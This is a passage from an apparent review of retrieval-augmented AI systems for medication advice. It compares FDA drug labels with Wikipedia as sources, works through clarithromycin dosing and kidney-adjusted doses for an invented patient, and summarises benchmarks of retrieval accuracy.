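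Most of these labels have nearly identical text, so a similarity search can return duplicates. If a system retrieves the five passages closest to "clarithromycin dose for pneumonia", all five could be the same paragraph from five companies, and the passage on kidney disease would be left out. Developers can avoid this by choosing one label first and searching only within it, as Rao and colleagues did with LiverTox monographs.

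### Searching by section, and where it fails

Because drug labels have fixed sections, a program that needs a drug's contraindications can request code 34070-3 and get the whole section without ranking any passages.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026) tested a system on the labels of five drugs. It correctly reported the approved uses, the advice for specific populations and the warnings for all five. However, each query named both the file and the section, so the test showed only that a model can report what a given section says, not that it can find the right one.

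Choosing the right text is harder, and clarithromycin illustrates several ways to get it wrong.

The system may pick the wrong formulation. For pneumonia, Proficient Rx's label lists a dose of 250 mg every 12 hours for ordinary clarithromycin tablets. *FDA Label for Clarithromycin*, a website's copy of the label from the manufacturer Lannett, lists 1 gram every 24 hours for 7 days for extended-release tablets, which is twice as much drug per day. Both labels match a query about clarithromycin for pneumonia, so a system could combine the dose from one with the interval from the other.

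The AI may cite a label for the wrong tablet strength. For example, Proficient Rx's label gives the pneumonia dose as 250 mg but covers only a 500 mg tablet with no line for splitting. The dose is right for the drug, but a patient couldn't easily take it using the cited product.

Splitting the label into short passages can cut a dosing table in two. In Proficient Rx's table for adults, "every 12 hours" appears only in the column heading. A passage that starts halfway down would give the pneumonia dose as 250 mg for 7 to 14 days, with no interval. Footnotes can also cause errors. One gives 500 mg for infections with the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, but nothing in the table refers to it. It almost certainly belongs to the row on chronic bronchitis, the only row with a range of doses, but a model could easily apply it to pneumonia and double the dose.

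A search for the pneumonia dose will find subsection 2.2, but the instruction to halve the dose in severe kidney disease is in subsection 2.6, which doesn't mention pneumonia. Retrieving all of section 2 avoids both this problem and the split table. The model then has more text to read, but the section is only a few pages long.

Finding the right subsection doesn't help if the model ignores the patient's details. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a prescription was safe for a particular patient, using 5,001 invented cases covering 87 common medicines. Removing the patient's profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 64.5% of the safe prescriptions. Training it on explanations that linked each risk to the patient's details cut this to 20.3%, and training it to check those details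 one by one before deciding cut it to 13.1%. The test drugs were not in the training cases, so the improvement came from better use of the patient's details rather than from learning more about the drugs.

### Checking the clarithromycin recommendation

Zhu and Wu published one medication recommendation from MedicalOS, for a patient with pneumonia. Proficient Rx's label covers the kind of tablet that the recommended dose implies, but it isn't the label MedicalOS linked. It can show whether the dose is the standard US one, but not whether the linked page contains every statement in the recommendation.

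| | MedicalOS | Proficient Rx's label |
|---|---|---|
| Dose for pneumonia | 250 mg | 250 mg |
| Interval | Every 12 hours | Every 12 hours |
| Duration | 7 to 14 days | 7 to 14 days, or 7 days for *H. influenzae* |
| Heart rhythm | Avoid in patients prone to abnormal rhythms | Same, with a list of conditions and drugs |
| "Patient-specific considerations" | Use only for bacterial infections | Same, as general advice for all patients |

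The dose, interval and duration all match. The entry under "patient-specific considerations" is less useful than its heading suggests because it applies to everyone who might take the drug.

The label also has seven groups of contraindications. It rules out clarithromycin for people allergic to it or to related antibiotics, and for people whose liver it has harmed before. It also rules out combining clarithromycin with certain drugs, including simvastatin and lovastatin, two cholesterol medicines that can cause severe muscle damage when taken with it. For people with kidney or liver impairment, the label rules out taking clarithromycin with the gout medicine colchicine. The published example gives only the start of the list of cautions, so readers can't tell whether MedicalOS included these combinations. To check for them, MedicalOS would also need the patient's medication list.

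The invented 74-year-old with severe kidney disease, a penicillin allergy and a warfarin prescription shows why the matching dose isn't enough. Her penicillin allergy doesn't rule out clarithromycin, which belongs to a different family of antibiotics. Her kidneys do affect the dose. The label halves it if creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 mL per minute. Clinicians often estimate this with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a woman is:

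clearance = 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

If she weighs 60 kg and her creatinine is 2.0 mg/dL, her estimated creatinine clearance is 0.85 × 66 × 60 / 144 = 23 mL per minute. Her daily dose should therefore be 250 mg, but the standard recommendation would give her 500 mg, with a citation that appears to support it. To avoid this, the system would have to retrieve subsection 2.6, find her weight and creatinine in the record and do the calculation. US clarithromycin labels also warn of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin and advise frequent blood tests.

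### Whether it is the right drug

The clarithromycin label gives doses for FDA-approved uses but doesn't compare the drug with other antibiotics. Proficient Rx's label covers mild to moderate community-acquired pneumonia (caught outside hospital) only when it is caused by certain bacteria that the drug can kill. Some strains of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, are resistant, according to the label.

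The sample medical report in Zhu and Wu's paper is for a patient with symptoms three days after gallbladder surgery. An image shows shadows at the base of the right lung. If the infection began after at least 48 hours in hospital, US guidelines would class it as hospital-acquired pneumonia. They recommend different antibiotics for this because the likely bacteria include some that clarithromycin treats poorly. The report's other possible explanation, a surgical complication, might not need an antibiotic.

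Zhu and Wu don't say whether the report and the medication recommendation are for the same patient. The timestamps are 92 seconds apart, which fits a single case but doesn't prove it. If they are for the same patient, MedicalOS may have recommended the wrong drug at a correctly copied dose. The recommendation gives the disease only as "Pneumonia", so the distinction between community-acquired and hospital-acquired was lost before the system wrote about the drug.

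Even for community-acquired pneumonia, the label and the guideline give different doses of clarithromycin. The 2019 guideline from the American Thoracic Society and the Infectious Diseases Society of America gives 500 mg twice a day, double the label's dose. It suggests the drug alone only for otherwise healthy outpatients, in areas where fewer than 25% of *S. pneumoniae* strains are resistant. A clinician checking the MedicalOS dose would find that it matches the label on DailyMed but is half the dose in the guideline.

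Labels can lag behind practice because they reflect the evidence that companies submitted for approval. Once a drug is available as a cheap generic, companies have little reason to pay for new trials and apply to change the labeled dose.

### Off-label use and other countries

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for a condition or type of patient, or at a dose, that the label doesn't cover. This is legal in the US, and some off-label use is standard care. The FDA controls how companies market a drug, but doctors can use their own judgement in prescribing it.

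Amitriptyline's US label covers only depression, with a usual starting dose of about 75 mg a day for outpatients. Doctors also prescribe it for nerve pain, usually starting at 10 to 25 mg at night. A system that treated the label as a complete list of acceptable uses would flag a normal prescription for nerve pain as an error. If it took the dose for nerve pain from the label, it could recommend several times the usual amount. A use missing from the label isn't necessarily wrong, but some off-label uses have little evidence behind them, so the system needs a guideline or the research literature to judge them.

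Amitriptyline is approved for nerve pain in the UK but not in the US, so the same prescription is on-label in one country and off-label in the other. UK product information lists taking clarithromycin with ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, as a contraindication, but Proficient Rx's US label does not. A hospital outside the US that used DailyMed could miss a warning that applies to its patients, or cite a product that its pharmacy doesn't stock.

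### Patient leaflets and a small model

Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, tested retrieval from Brazilian patient leaflets, the plain-language documents that come with medicines. They asked 62 doctors, nurses and dentists to write prescriptions for simulated patients. One of three systems then wrote instructions for the patient: ChatGPT-4.0, Llama-3.1-8B, or Llama-3.1-8B with passages from leaflets published by Brazil's medicines regulator. The professionals rated the instructions without knowing which system had written them. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 that gave the most weight to correctness. Each system received 66 ratings.

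| | Llama | Llama with leaflets | ChatGPT-4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 66.5 | 79.9 | 88.4 |
| Could lead to incorrect use | 19 | 19 | 15 |
| Vague or contradictory | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Factual errors (not medical) | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Unrelated or meaningless content | 9 | 6 | 7 |

Retrieval raised Llama's median score by 13.4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.44). Its instructions became more complete, and completeness was the only criterion on which the combined score rose significantly (P = 0.04). They also contained fewer vague or contradictory statements. Reis and colleagues compared the error counts across all three systems at once, so their tests don't show whether leaflets alone caused that reduction.

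The leaflets did not reduce the most dangerous errors. Both with and without leaflets, the professionals judged in 19 of 66 ratings that the instructions could lead a patient to use the medicine incorrectly. Reis and colleagues don't trace the causes, but the leaflets may not have helped because they describe a drug in general, while safe instructions depend on the particular prescription. The leaflets didn't make the language simpler either, and the instructions written with them scored slightly worse for excessive technical detail.

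The scores are rough because professionals sometimes disagreed widely about the same text and the random assignment left gaps. Nobody rated the leaflet version on the scenario where plain Llama had its lowest median score, 26.8. This gap may have made retrieval look slightly better than it was.

### Systems that query labels during a competition

CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested systems on questions about choosing treatments and predicting side effects. Several systems could look up drug labels while answering.

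Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, added DailyMed to the existing system TxAgent. TxAgent's language model rewrites the question, and a second model picks the ten most suitable tools from a large collection by comparing the question with each tool's short description. The language model then chooses which tools to use, reads the results and either searches again or answers.

TxAgent already had tools that retrieved single fields from openFDA, the FDA's public data service. These return short text, but a broad question may need several calls in a row. The DailyMed tool returns the full label at once, which is much longer but includes qualifications that a single field might omit. On the competition's 459 practice questions, TxAgent scored highest with DailyMed added. Competitors used the same questions to develop their systems, so the score may be somewhat inflated.

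Cofala and colleagues also examined why lookups failed. The model sometimes repeated a request because it got the names of the tool's input fields wrong, or chose an unsuitable tool when a better one was available. Some requests didn't return the expected information. These failures occur before the model has read any label, and a clinician who sees only the final answer can't detect them.

*Plan–Act–Verify* (2025) describes a simpler system and reports separate scores for its parts. A model first lists the facts it needs, then queries approved sources, including FDA labels and DailyMed, and condenses the results into short notes that identify their source. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.520 without the tools and 0.543 with them. Extra training on the task raised its score without tools to 0.671, and the tools raised it further to 0.696. Across the models tested, the tools added an average of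 0.019.

Access to labels and other drug data therefore helped much less than training did. Perhaps most questions needed reasoning rather than a missing fact, or the short notes left out important details. The benefit of the extra training may also have been narrower than it looked, since the best trained version answered 88 of 92 validation questions correctly, a far higher share than it did on the competition's test.

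*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026), a review of 83 drug safety studies, found much larger gains from retrieval on narrower tasks. In one evaluation it cites, adding retrieval raised the accuracy of data retrieval from 8.3% to 78.3%. Labels are best suited to looking up recorded facts, while choosing a treatment also depends on facts about the patient.

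### Which errors a label could have prevented

The clearest evidence on that difference comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), in which gpt-oss-120b reviewed the records of 277 real patients in England for medication problems. The model had no outside sources and received only coded data, without doctors' free-text notes. An experienced clinician judged the problems it found and the changes it proposed.

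The model found a problem in all 206 patients who had one, but its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 (46.9%). The true percentage may be lower, because the clinician saw the model's answers while judging each case. Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures. The last column below is a rough estimate, based on their descriptions, of how many a label lookup might have prevented.

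| Type of failure | Number | Preventable with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Acting too confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Few |
| Applying a standard rule that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Few |
| Misunderstanding how UK health care works | 30 | Few |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Up to 14 |
| Right goal, unsafe way of reaching it | 23 | About 4 |

Five of the 25 factual errors were about what a medicine contains, which a label would settle. The model misidentified Monomil XL, a UK brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, in three patients' cases. It implied that the product contained the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, was a calcium channel blocker in another, and was an opioid in the third. Correcting these errors would require a UK source, since DailyMed covers US products. Eleven more errors were misstated thresholds from UK clinical guidelines, which labels usually don't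 contain. The remaining nine were gaps in pharmacology, such as treating a cream as if the body absorbed it like a tablet, and a label might have corrected some of them.

Labels could also have helped in four cases where the model advised abruptly stopping a drug that patients need to taper, since labels often include tapering instructions. By a generous count, labels could have prevented about 18 of the 178 failures, or 10%.

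Most of the other failures were in applying knowledge to a particular patient. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. A 56-year-old woman took 3.75 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains the full dose. The model treated this as a duplicate prescription and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Its instructions included the advice that doctors often combine tablets this way and that it should consider whether a patient was near the end of life. Since the model made these mistakes despite having the relevant advice, adding a drug label to its input might not have helped.

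More label text could have strengthened a harmful recommendation. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat was taking verapamil, which can worsen heart failure. The model recommended stopping it immediately. The reviewing clinician objected that the drug was probably controlling her heart rate, and that a doctor should find out why she was taking it and consider a safer alternative before changing it. This was the only one of the 178 failures rated as potentially causing severe harm. A verapamil label would have supported the model's warning, because it lists serious heart failure as a reason to avoid the drug, but the model couldn't have learned from it why her doctor had prescribed verapamil.

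## Wikipedia as a medical source

MedicalOS takes its treatment advice from "DailyMed or Wikipedia", and Zhu and Wu do not describe a rule for choosing between them. A dose in its output could come from a label that a drug company submitted to the FDA or from an article that anyone can edit. They chose Wikipedia for its accessibility, coverage and readable summaries of how drugs work. These qualities suit explanations, but a prescriber also needs a source that is complete and up to date.

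### Who writes and checks the articles

English Wikipedia has more than 45,000 articles on medical topics, and readers open them nearly 1.8 billion times a year, according to *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* (2024). The articles' authors include physicians, researchers, medical students and patients. Anyone can edit most articles, and edits normally appear immediately.

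Wikipedia's general policy requires that readers be able to verify every statement against a published source. Its guideline on reliable medical sources is stricter and requires editors to rely on secondary sources, ideally systematic reviews and other review articles. Wiki Education's *Poor medical sources*, a training page from a non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, tells new editors to avoid nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews, even papers by leading researchers. In principle, a good medical article on Wikipedia therefore summarises reviews and leaves out the single small studies that a PubMed search often returns. However, a 2020 copy of the medical sources guideline notes that articles "are not meant to provide medical advice".

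Volunteers check most edits after they go live. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* (2020) lists their tools. Editors can add a page to a watchlist, which notifies them when it changes, or scan a public list of recent edits. Automatic filters and bots catch some crude damage. English Wikipedia's administrators, who numbered 1,194 at the time, can block an editor or restrict who may edit a contested page.

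Volunteers also grade articles, from "stub" (very little information) up to "featured article" (detailed and peer reviewed). A retrieval system could use the grades to leave out stubs, though an article may have changed since it was graded.

*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues, 2014) cites two early studies of how quickly editors repair damaged articles. The first, from 2004, found that editors repaired most large acts of vandalism within minutes. The second, from 2007, found that they repaired 42% of damaged articles within one viewing, but 11% were still damaged after 100 viewings. A retrieval system can copy a page before it is repaired, and a prebuilt index keeps the damaged text until someone rebuilds it. A wrong number in a plausible sentence is also harder to spot than an insult or a deleted paragraph.

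### Rules on AI-written text

On 20 March 2026, the editors of English Wikipedia accepted a ban on using language models to write articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. An earlier guideline had barred editors only from generating new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the new one also covers existing articles and that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion.

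Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance. The guideline urges caution even for light editing, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it. Writing style alone is not enough evidence to punish an editor, since some people write like language models.

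Each language edition sets its own rules. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that German editors voted 208 to 108 for a stricter ban, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. The ban also covers text that a model has only edited. A hospital that draws on several language editions therefore gets text written under different rules.

The ban can't remove text that editors added before it. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports on a panel where a university teacher described AI-written passages already in the articles her students were editing. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, said that models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Another teacher on the panel found a mismatch between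 text and source in every passage that a detection program had flagged. These accounts come from a few people, including the head of the company that makes the detector, and the courses they described were in art history and first-year writing. They don't show how common the problem is in medical articles.

AI-written material also enters Wikipedia through its references. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia has more than 30,000 references to French-language news sites that the publication Next identified as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia's medical guideline excludes the popular press, so it should keep most of these sites out of the references for medical claims, but only where editors enforce it.

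A clinician who opens a cited Wikipedia article expects a check independent of the model that wrote the report. If another model wrote the cited passage, the passage and the report could agree because both models learned the same error, which would make the grounding circular.

### Accuracy and completeness of drug articles

*Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* (2020) counted 47 studies of the quality of Wikipedia's health content, more than half of the studies in the review. Most of the 47 copy the design of a 2005 test by the journal *Nature*, in which experts looked for errors in 42 science articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

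Kräenbring and colleagues ran the most detailed test of Wikipedia's drug articles. They picked 100 drugs at random from a list of 300 that medical students in Munich have to learn. For each drug, they collected every statement about its uses, mechanism, side effects, contraindications and pharmacokinetics that appeared in both of the two standard German pharmacology textbooks they used. They then looked for each statement in the March 2013 version of German Wikipedia. In June 2014 they repeated the test in English for 50 drugs, using two English-language textbooks.

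| | German Wikipedia | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.7% | Similar |
| Completeness, all categories | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| Completeness, pharmacokinetics and interactions | 68.0% | 87.2% |

Wikipedia was accurate in the sense that it almost always agreed with the textbook statements it covered. Its completeness, the share of textbook statements it covered, was much lower. A prescriber needs both accuracy and completeness, because an article can be free of errors and still omit the warning that matters for the patient.

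Kräenbring and colleagues counted drug interactions under pharmacokinetics, the least complete category in both languages. German Wikipedia lacked nearly a third of the pharmacokinetic statements. Six pharmacology lecturers reviewed all 224 missing statements and judged 84 relevant to a basic course. Counting only those 84 as missing would put completeness at 93.9% for teaching. Patients on several medicines may still need facts that a student can do without, such as an uncommon interaction.

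The 99.7% doesn't cover doses, which were not among the five categories. The researchers also checked only statements that both textbooks contained, which in German was about 55% of the textbook material. They did not check anything else that Wikipedia stated, where errors would be more likely than in facts that every textbook repeats.

Studies that compared Wikipedia with references for working clinicians were less favourable. Kräenbring and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Clauson and colleagues in which the Medscape drug reference answered 82.5% of a fixed set of questions and Wikipedia answered 40%. Wikipedia's gaps were mainly in doses, interactions and contraindications. The missing doses were partly deliberate, because Wikipedia's style guide for drug articles discourages detailed dosing. In 2011, Kupferberg and Protus examined the articles on five statins (cholesterol medicines),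 found them incomplete and inconsistent, and advised against using Wikipedia as the only source. Kräenbring and colleagues re-examined these articles and reported that they had improved, but published no figures.

Later studies have mostly measured other things. *A comparison of the content and primary literature support* (2018) compared Wikipedia with Lexicomp, a commercial drug reference, and found that Wikipedia's drug information was not always comprehensive. *Wikipedia in Vascular Surgery Medical Education* (Yacob, Lotfi and colleagues, 2020) compared eight articles with a surgery textbook for quality, readability and omissions. *Evaluation of the Liver Disease Information in Baidu Encyclopedia and Wikipedia* (Sun, Yang and Zheng, 2021) followed articles on liver disease for three years. No study since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 appears to have repeated the textbook comparison that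 produced the 99.7% figure. That figure is more than ten years old and describes articles people wrote before language models were widely available.

### How soon safety warnings appear

A drug's Wikipedia page can also become incomplete over time, because regulators add warnings to old drugs. *Drug Safety in the Digital Age* (Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, 2014) checked when Wikipedia pages mentioned the new safety warnings that the FDA issued for prescription medicines in 2011 and 2012. The warnings covered 22 drugs (HospiMedica, *Wikipedia dominates internet drug information*). Gaffney (2014) gives the main results in *Researchers Say FDA Should Take More Active Role*.

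| When the page included the warning | Share of pages | Approximate number of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks | 41% | 9 |
| Later | 23% | 5 |
| Still unchanged after more than a year | 36% | 8 |

The late updates took 42 days on average. Pages on drugs for common conditions tended to be updated sooner, perhaps because more volunteers watch them. Page views rose by an average of 175% on the day of a warning, when the articles were most likely to be out of date.

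The study covered only 22 drugs and is as old as the textbook comparison. Editors or bots may be faster now, but there seems to be no newer measurement. DailyMed labels can also be late, as the clarithromycin labels were. But unlike Wikipedia editors, drug companies have a legal duty to update their labels.

Wikipedia citations to retracted research can take years to correct. According to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), retracted papers in the health sciences are more than three times as likely to be cited on Wikipedia as papers that were never retracted, and the median time to correct such a citation was 1,846 days, or about five years. Part of the difference in citation rates may arise because papers that draw public attention are more likely both to be cited on Wikipedia and to get the scrutiny that leads to retraction. Even so, readers may rely on the retracted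 findings until the citation is corrected.

### Advantages, objections and replies

Wikipedia's main advantage for a retrieval system is breadth. It has about five times as many medical articles as StatPearls has documents, though some of them are about hospitals or notable doctors. English Wikipedia had a separate article on every drug that Kräenbring and colleagues looked up except unfractionated heparin. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, points out that it covers many topics only superficially. A system can therefore find an article on almost any topic, but the article may not have enough detail.

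Wikipedia's licence is also a practical advantage. Anyone may copy and adapt the text if they credit it, so a developer can index the whole encyclopedia. UpToDate's terms don't allow developers to index its content this way.

Supporters also value Wikipedia's plain explanations, but the evidence that they are plain is mixed, at least in German. Kräenbring and colleagues scored samples on a readability scale from 0 (very difficult) to 100 (very easy). Wikipedia's drug articles averaged 7.1 and the textbooks 7.4, and both levels require a university education. A model can rewrite a difficult passage in simpler words, but the patient then reads the model's wording instead of the source's.

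Links between Wikipedia articles are useful because they connect related ideas. The article on pneumonia, for example, links to a separate one on hospital-acquired pneumonia. The MedicalOS drug recommendation lost the distinction between the two. A system benefits only if it follows the links, and most systems lose them when they split pages into passages of plain text.

Critics object that nobody is accountable for a Wikipedia article. In the German sample, an average of 143 editors had worked on each drug article, about half of them registered users and the rest anonymous contributors and bots. The usual reply is that accountability lies with the cited sources, so readers should follow the references. The University of Pittsburgh's health sciences library, HSLS, advises readers to look for recent reviews and official guidelines among them, and to be wary of articles whose references are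 few, old or mostly individual studies. If the useful evidence is in a review that the article cites, an AI system can use Wikipedia to find the review, then retrieve it and cite it directly, which removes a step between the claim and its support.

Another objection is that a page can change after a system reads it and before a clinician checks it. For example, on 23 March 2026, Adair quoted Wikipedia's AI guideline as allowing models to suggest "refinements" to an editor's own writing. Four days later, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a narrower version that allowed only "basic copyedits". An ordinary link cited for the first wording would have taken readers to the second.

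Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page and gives each one a number that a link can include. *Research Citations Building Trust in Wikipedia* (2024) cites a Wikipedia article this way. A clinician who opens such a link sees the exact text the system used and can compare it with the current version. Few medical references offer this. The link also preserves any error in that version, so a careful system would store the old version as a record and compare it with the current one before a clinician signs the report.

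A system could also use the public edit history to skip a page that someone edited in the past few hours, or to prefer the last version that had stood for several weeks. Either rule would avoid most short-lived vandalism, but it would also delay new safety warnings and would not protect against slow, deliberate promotion. Sage Ross told the Wiki Education panel that AI makes it easy to write promotional text in Wikipedia's neutral tone, and that even obscure articles have become targets because chatbots pick up new edits quickly. The page for a little-used drug, with few editors watching it, would be an easy target.

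### Explaining a term and supporting a dose

Suppose the report on the surgical patient uses the word "cholecystectomy", and a system adds "removal of the gallbladder" with a link to Wikipedia. The definition is stable, textbooks agree on it, and a clinician would quickly notice an error. It is correct even if the article omits half of what is known about the operation. Wikipedia did very well on this kind of basic, widely shared fact in 2013 and 2014. A patient reading discharge instructions is less able to spot an error, but a slightly loose definition is unlikely to change the treatment.

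A dose is different because it depends on details that Wikipedia's drug articles may leave out. The invented 74-year-old with severe kidney disease needs half the usual amount of clarithromycin. Editors who follow the style guide would have little reason to include that adjustment. A model that finds no dose on the page may supply one from memory and still cite the page, much as GPT-4o did with LiverTox's letter grades.

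Contraindications are riskier still, because a system has to draw conclusions from what the page doesn't mention. If an article on clarithromycin doesn't mention lurasidone, either the combination is safe or nobody has added the warning, and the system can't tell which from the text. A drug label may be out of date, but its list of contraindications is meant to be complete.

A developer could build this distinction into the software. It would accept Wikipedia as support for definitions and background, but require a passage from a label or a guideline for a dose, interaction or contraindication. If the search found neither, the system would leave the field blank for the prescriber. MedicalOS would have to apply this restriction before the medication step, because the medical report already contains a treatment plan.

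## How the choice of source changes accuracy

Taking definitions from Wikipedia and doses from drug labels makes sense only if the source affects how often the text is right. Researchers test this by asking one model the same questions several times and changing only the corpus it searches. The three main comparisons used various combinations of PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls and textbooks, but none included drug labels.

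### MIRAGE: five corpora and five sets of questions

In 2024, Xiong and colleagues published the first large comparison, together with their MedRAG toolkit. They tested 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and model on their benchmark, MIRAGE, which has 7,663 multiple-choice questions. The models are now old, but later studies reused the questions and the corpora.

Three of MIRAGE's question sets come from exams. MedQA has 1,273 questions from the US licensing exam, MedMCQA has 4,183 from Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU-Med has 1,089 from the medical parts of a general knowledge test. The other two sets ask about research findings. PubMedQA has 500 yes-no-maybe questions based on PubMed abstracts, and BioASQ has 618 yes-or-no questions from the biomedical literature. Xiong and colleagues removed the accompanying abstracts from both sets, so the system had to find the evidence itself.

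The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5, the model that gained most from retrieval. The system searched using only the question, merged the rankings of four retrievers and gave the model 32 passages.

| Corpus | MMLU-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (memory) | 72.9% | 65.0% | 55.3% | 36.0% | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| PubMed | 73.4% | 64.7% | 54.8% | 67.2% | 88.5% | 69.7% |
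| StatPearls | 73.8% | 65.1% | 53.8% | 30.6% | 59.7% | 56.6% |
| Textbooks | 75.8% | 66.1% | 55.6% | 30.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| Wikipedia | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.5% | 31.0% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| All four | 75.5% | 66.6% | 58.0% | 67.4% | 90.3% | 71.6% |

PubMed's lead in the last column comes entirely from the two research sets. The search was often easy for PubMedQA because the abstract behind each question was in the corpus, and it ranked first 79.6% of the time. On the three exam sets alone, average accuracy is 64.4% from memory, 64.3% with either PubMed or StatPearls, 64.2% with Wikipedia, 65.8% with textbooks and 66.7% with all four sources combined. Each exam score has a standard error of about 0.8 to 1.4 points, so these results give little reason to prefer one source to another for exam questions.

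The wrong source lowered accuracy by more than the right source raised it on exams. GPT-3.5's score on BioASQ fell by about 14 points when it was given passages from StatPearls or textbooks. Textbooks seldom report the result of a particular study, so the model probably received 32 passages on the right topic without the finding it needed. It may have taken the absence of support as a "no", although Xiong and colleagues don't examine this.

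The combined corpus did best on average because the search could draw on different sources for different questions. Wikipedia supplied more than half of the passages in the combined corpus but a much smaller share of those retrieved. The search retrieved more from textbooks and StatPearls for exam questions, and more from PubMed for research questions. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend the combined corpus to developers who have the resources to use it, and PubMed to those who want only one source.

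The retriever changed the results as much as the corpus did. With PubMed, the system answered 88.5% of BioASQ questions correctly when it ranked passages by BM25 and 75.7% when it used SPECTER, an embedding model for scientific articles. SPECTER was trained to identify similar articles rather than articles that answer a question. A developer who tested PubMed only with SPECTER could conclude that PubMed was hardly better than no source.

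GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, improved its average from 73.4% to 80.0% with the combined corpus. The whole gain came from the research questions, while GPT-4's scores on all three exam sets fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points. Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern in stronger models.

### Two later comparisons

*MRAG*, the January 2026 benchmark, covers 13 datasets and 14,816 test items in English and Chinese. It compared corpora on three English tasks, again with GPT-3.5. Two of them, PubMedQA and MedQA, are also in MIRAGE. In the third, DRKG, the model must identify how two items in a medical database, such as a drug and a disease, are related.

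| Corpus | PubMedQA | MedQA | DRKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks | 68.5% | 67.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia | 57.4% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
| Both of the above | 68.7% | 67.3% | 35.4% |
| Live web search | 60.2% | 66.3% | 33.8% |

Wikipedia was the weakest corpus on every task, and adding it to the medical sources changed accuracy by 0.3 points or less. The test didn't separate PubMed from StatPearls and textbooks, so it doesn't show which of them contributed most to accuracy. The results also don't apply to Chinese Wikipedia, because for the Chinese tasks the system searched the web and a company's private collection.

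MRAG and MIRAGE report opposite effects of Wikipedia on PubMedQA accuracy. In MRAG, GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% without retrieval and 57.4% with Wikipedia. In MIRAGE, Wikipedia lowered its score from 36.0% to 31.0%. The MRAG system gave the model 8 passages instead of 32, used a different retriever and had the model revise its first answer. Neither study tests which of these differences mattered, but the gap is a reason not to quote a single figure for how much a source helps.

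Kim and colleagues used their repaired system, which searches with a draft answer and filters the retrieved passages, to compare PubMed alone, Wikipedia alone, a set of medical references (textbooks, StatPearls and clinical guidelines) and everything combined. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on five types of query: basic biomedical knowledge, clinical knowledge, clinical decisions, the JAMA cases and the hospital skin consultations.

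Only the combined corpus made both models more accurate than answering from memory on every type of query. Wikipedia and the medical references each lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases when used alone, even after the filter removed passages it classified as irrelevant. JAMA publishes these cases because they are difficult, and the deciding detail may appear only in a case report, which would be in PubMed but not in a textbook. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they compared corpora only with the two Llama models, which gain more from retrieval than stronger models do.

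Unless the developer restricts the sources for doses, a system that searches the combined corpus can support a dose with a Wikipedia article because that article ranked highest. Accuracy on these questions doesn't measure this risk.

### Why exam questions are a weak guide

Exam questions usually list a few options with one right answer, so a model can find it by eliminating the others. A model drafting a prescription has to produce the dose, interval and duration without any options to choose from, and add the contraindications that matter for the patient. An exam score also can't fall because of an omission, since each question asks for only one thing.

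The exam also supplies the relevant facts about the patient, such as kidney function and allergies. In a hospital record, the system has to find these facts among years of notes and recognise that they matter.

The question sets also overlap with the corpora. PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed, and the textbooks in MedRAG are ones that students use to prepare for the US licensing exam. This gave PubMed an advantage on PubMedQA and the textbooks an advantage on the licensing-exam questions. A hospital's questions about its own patients wouldn't favour a corpus in this way.

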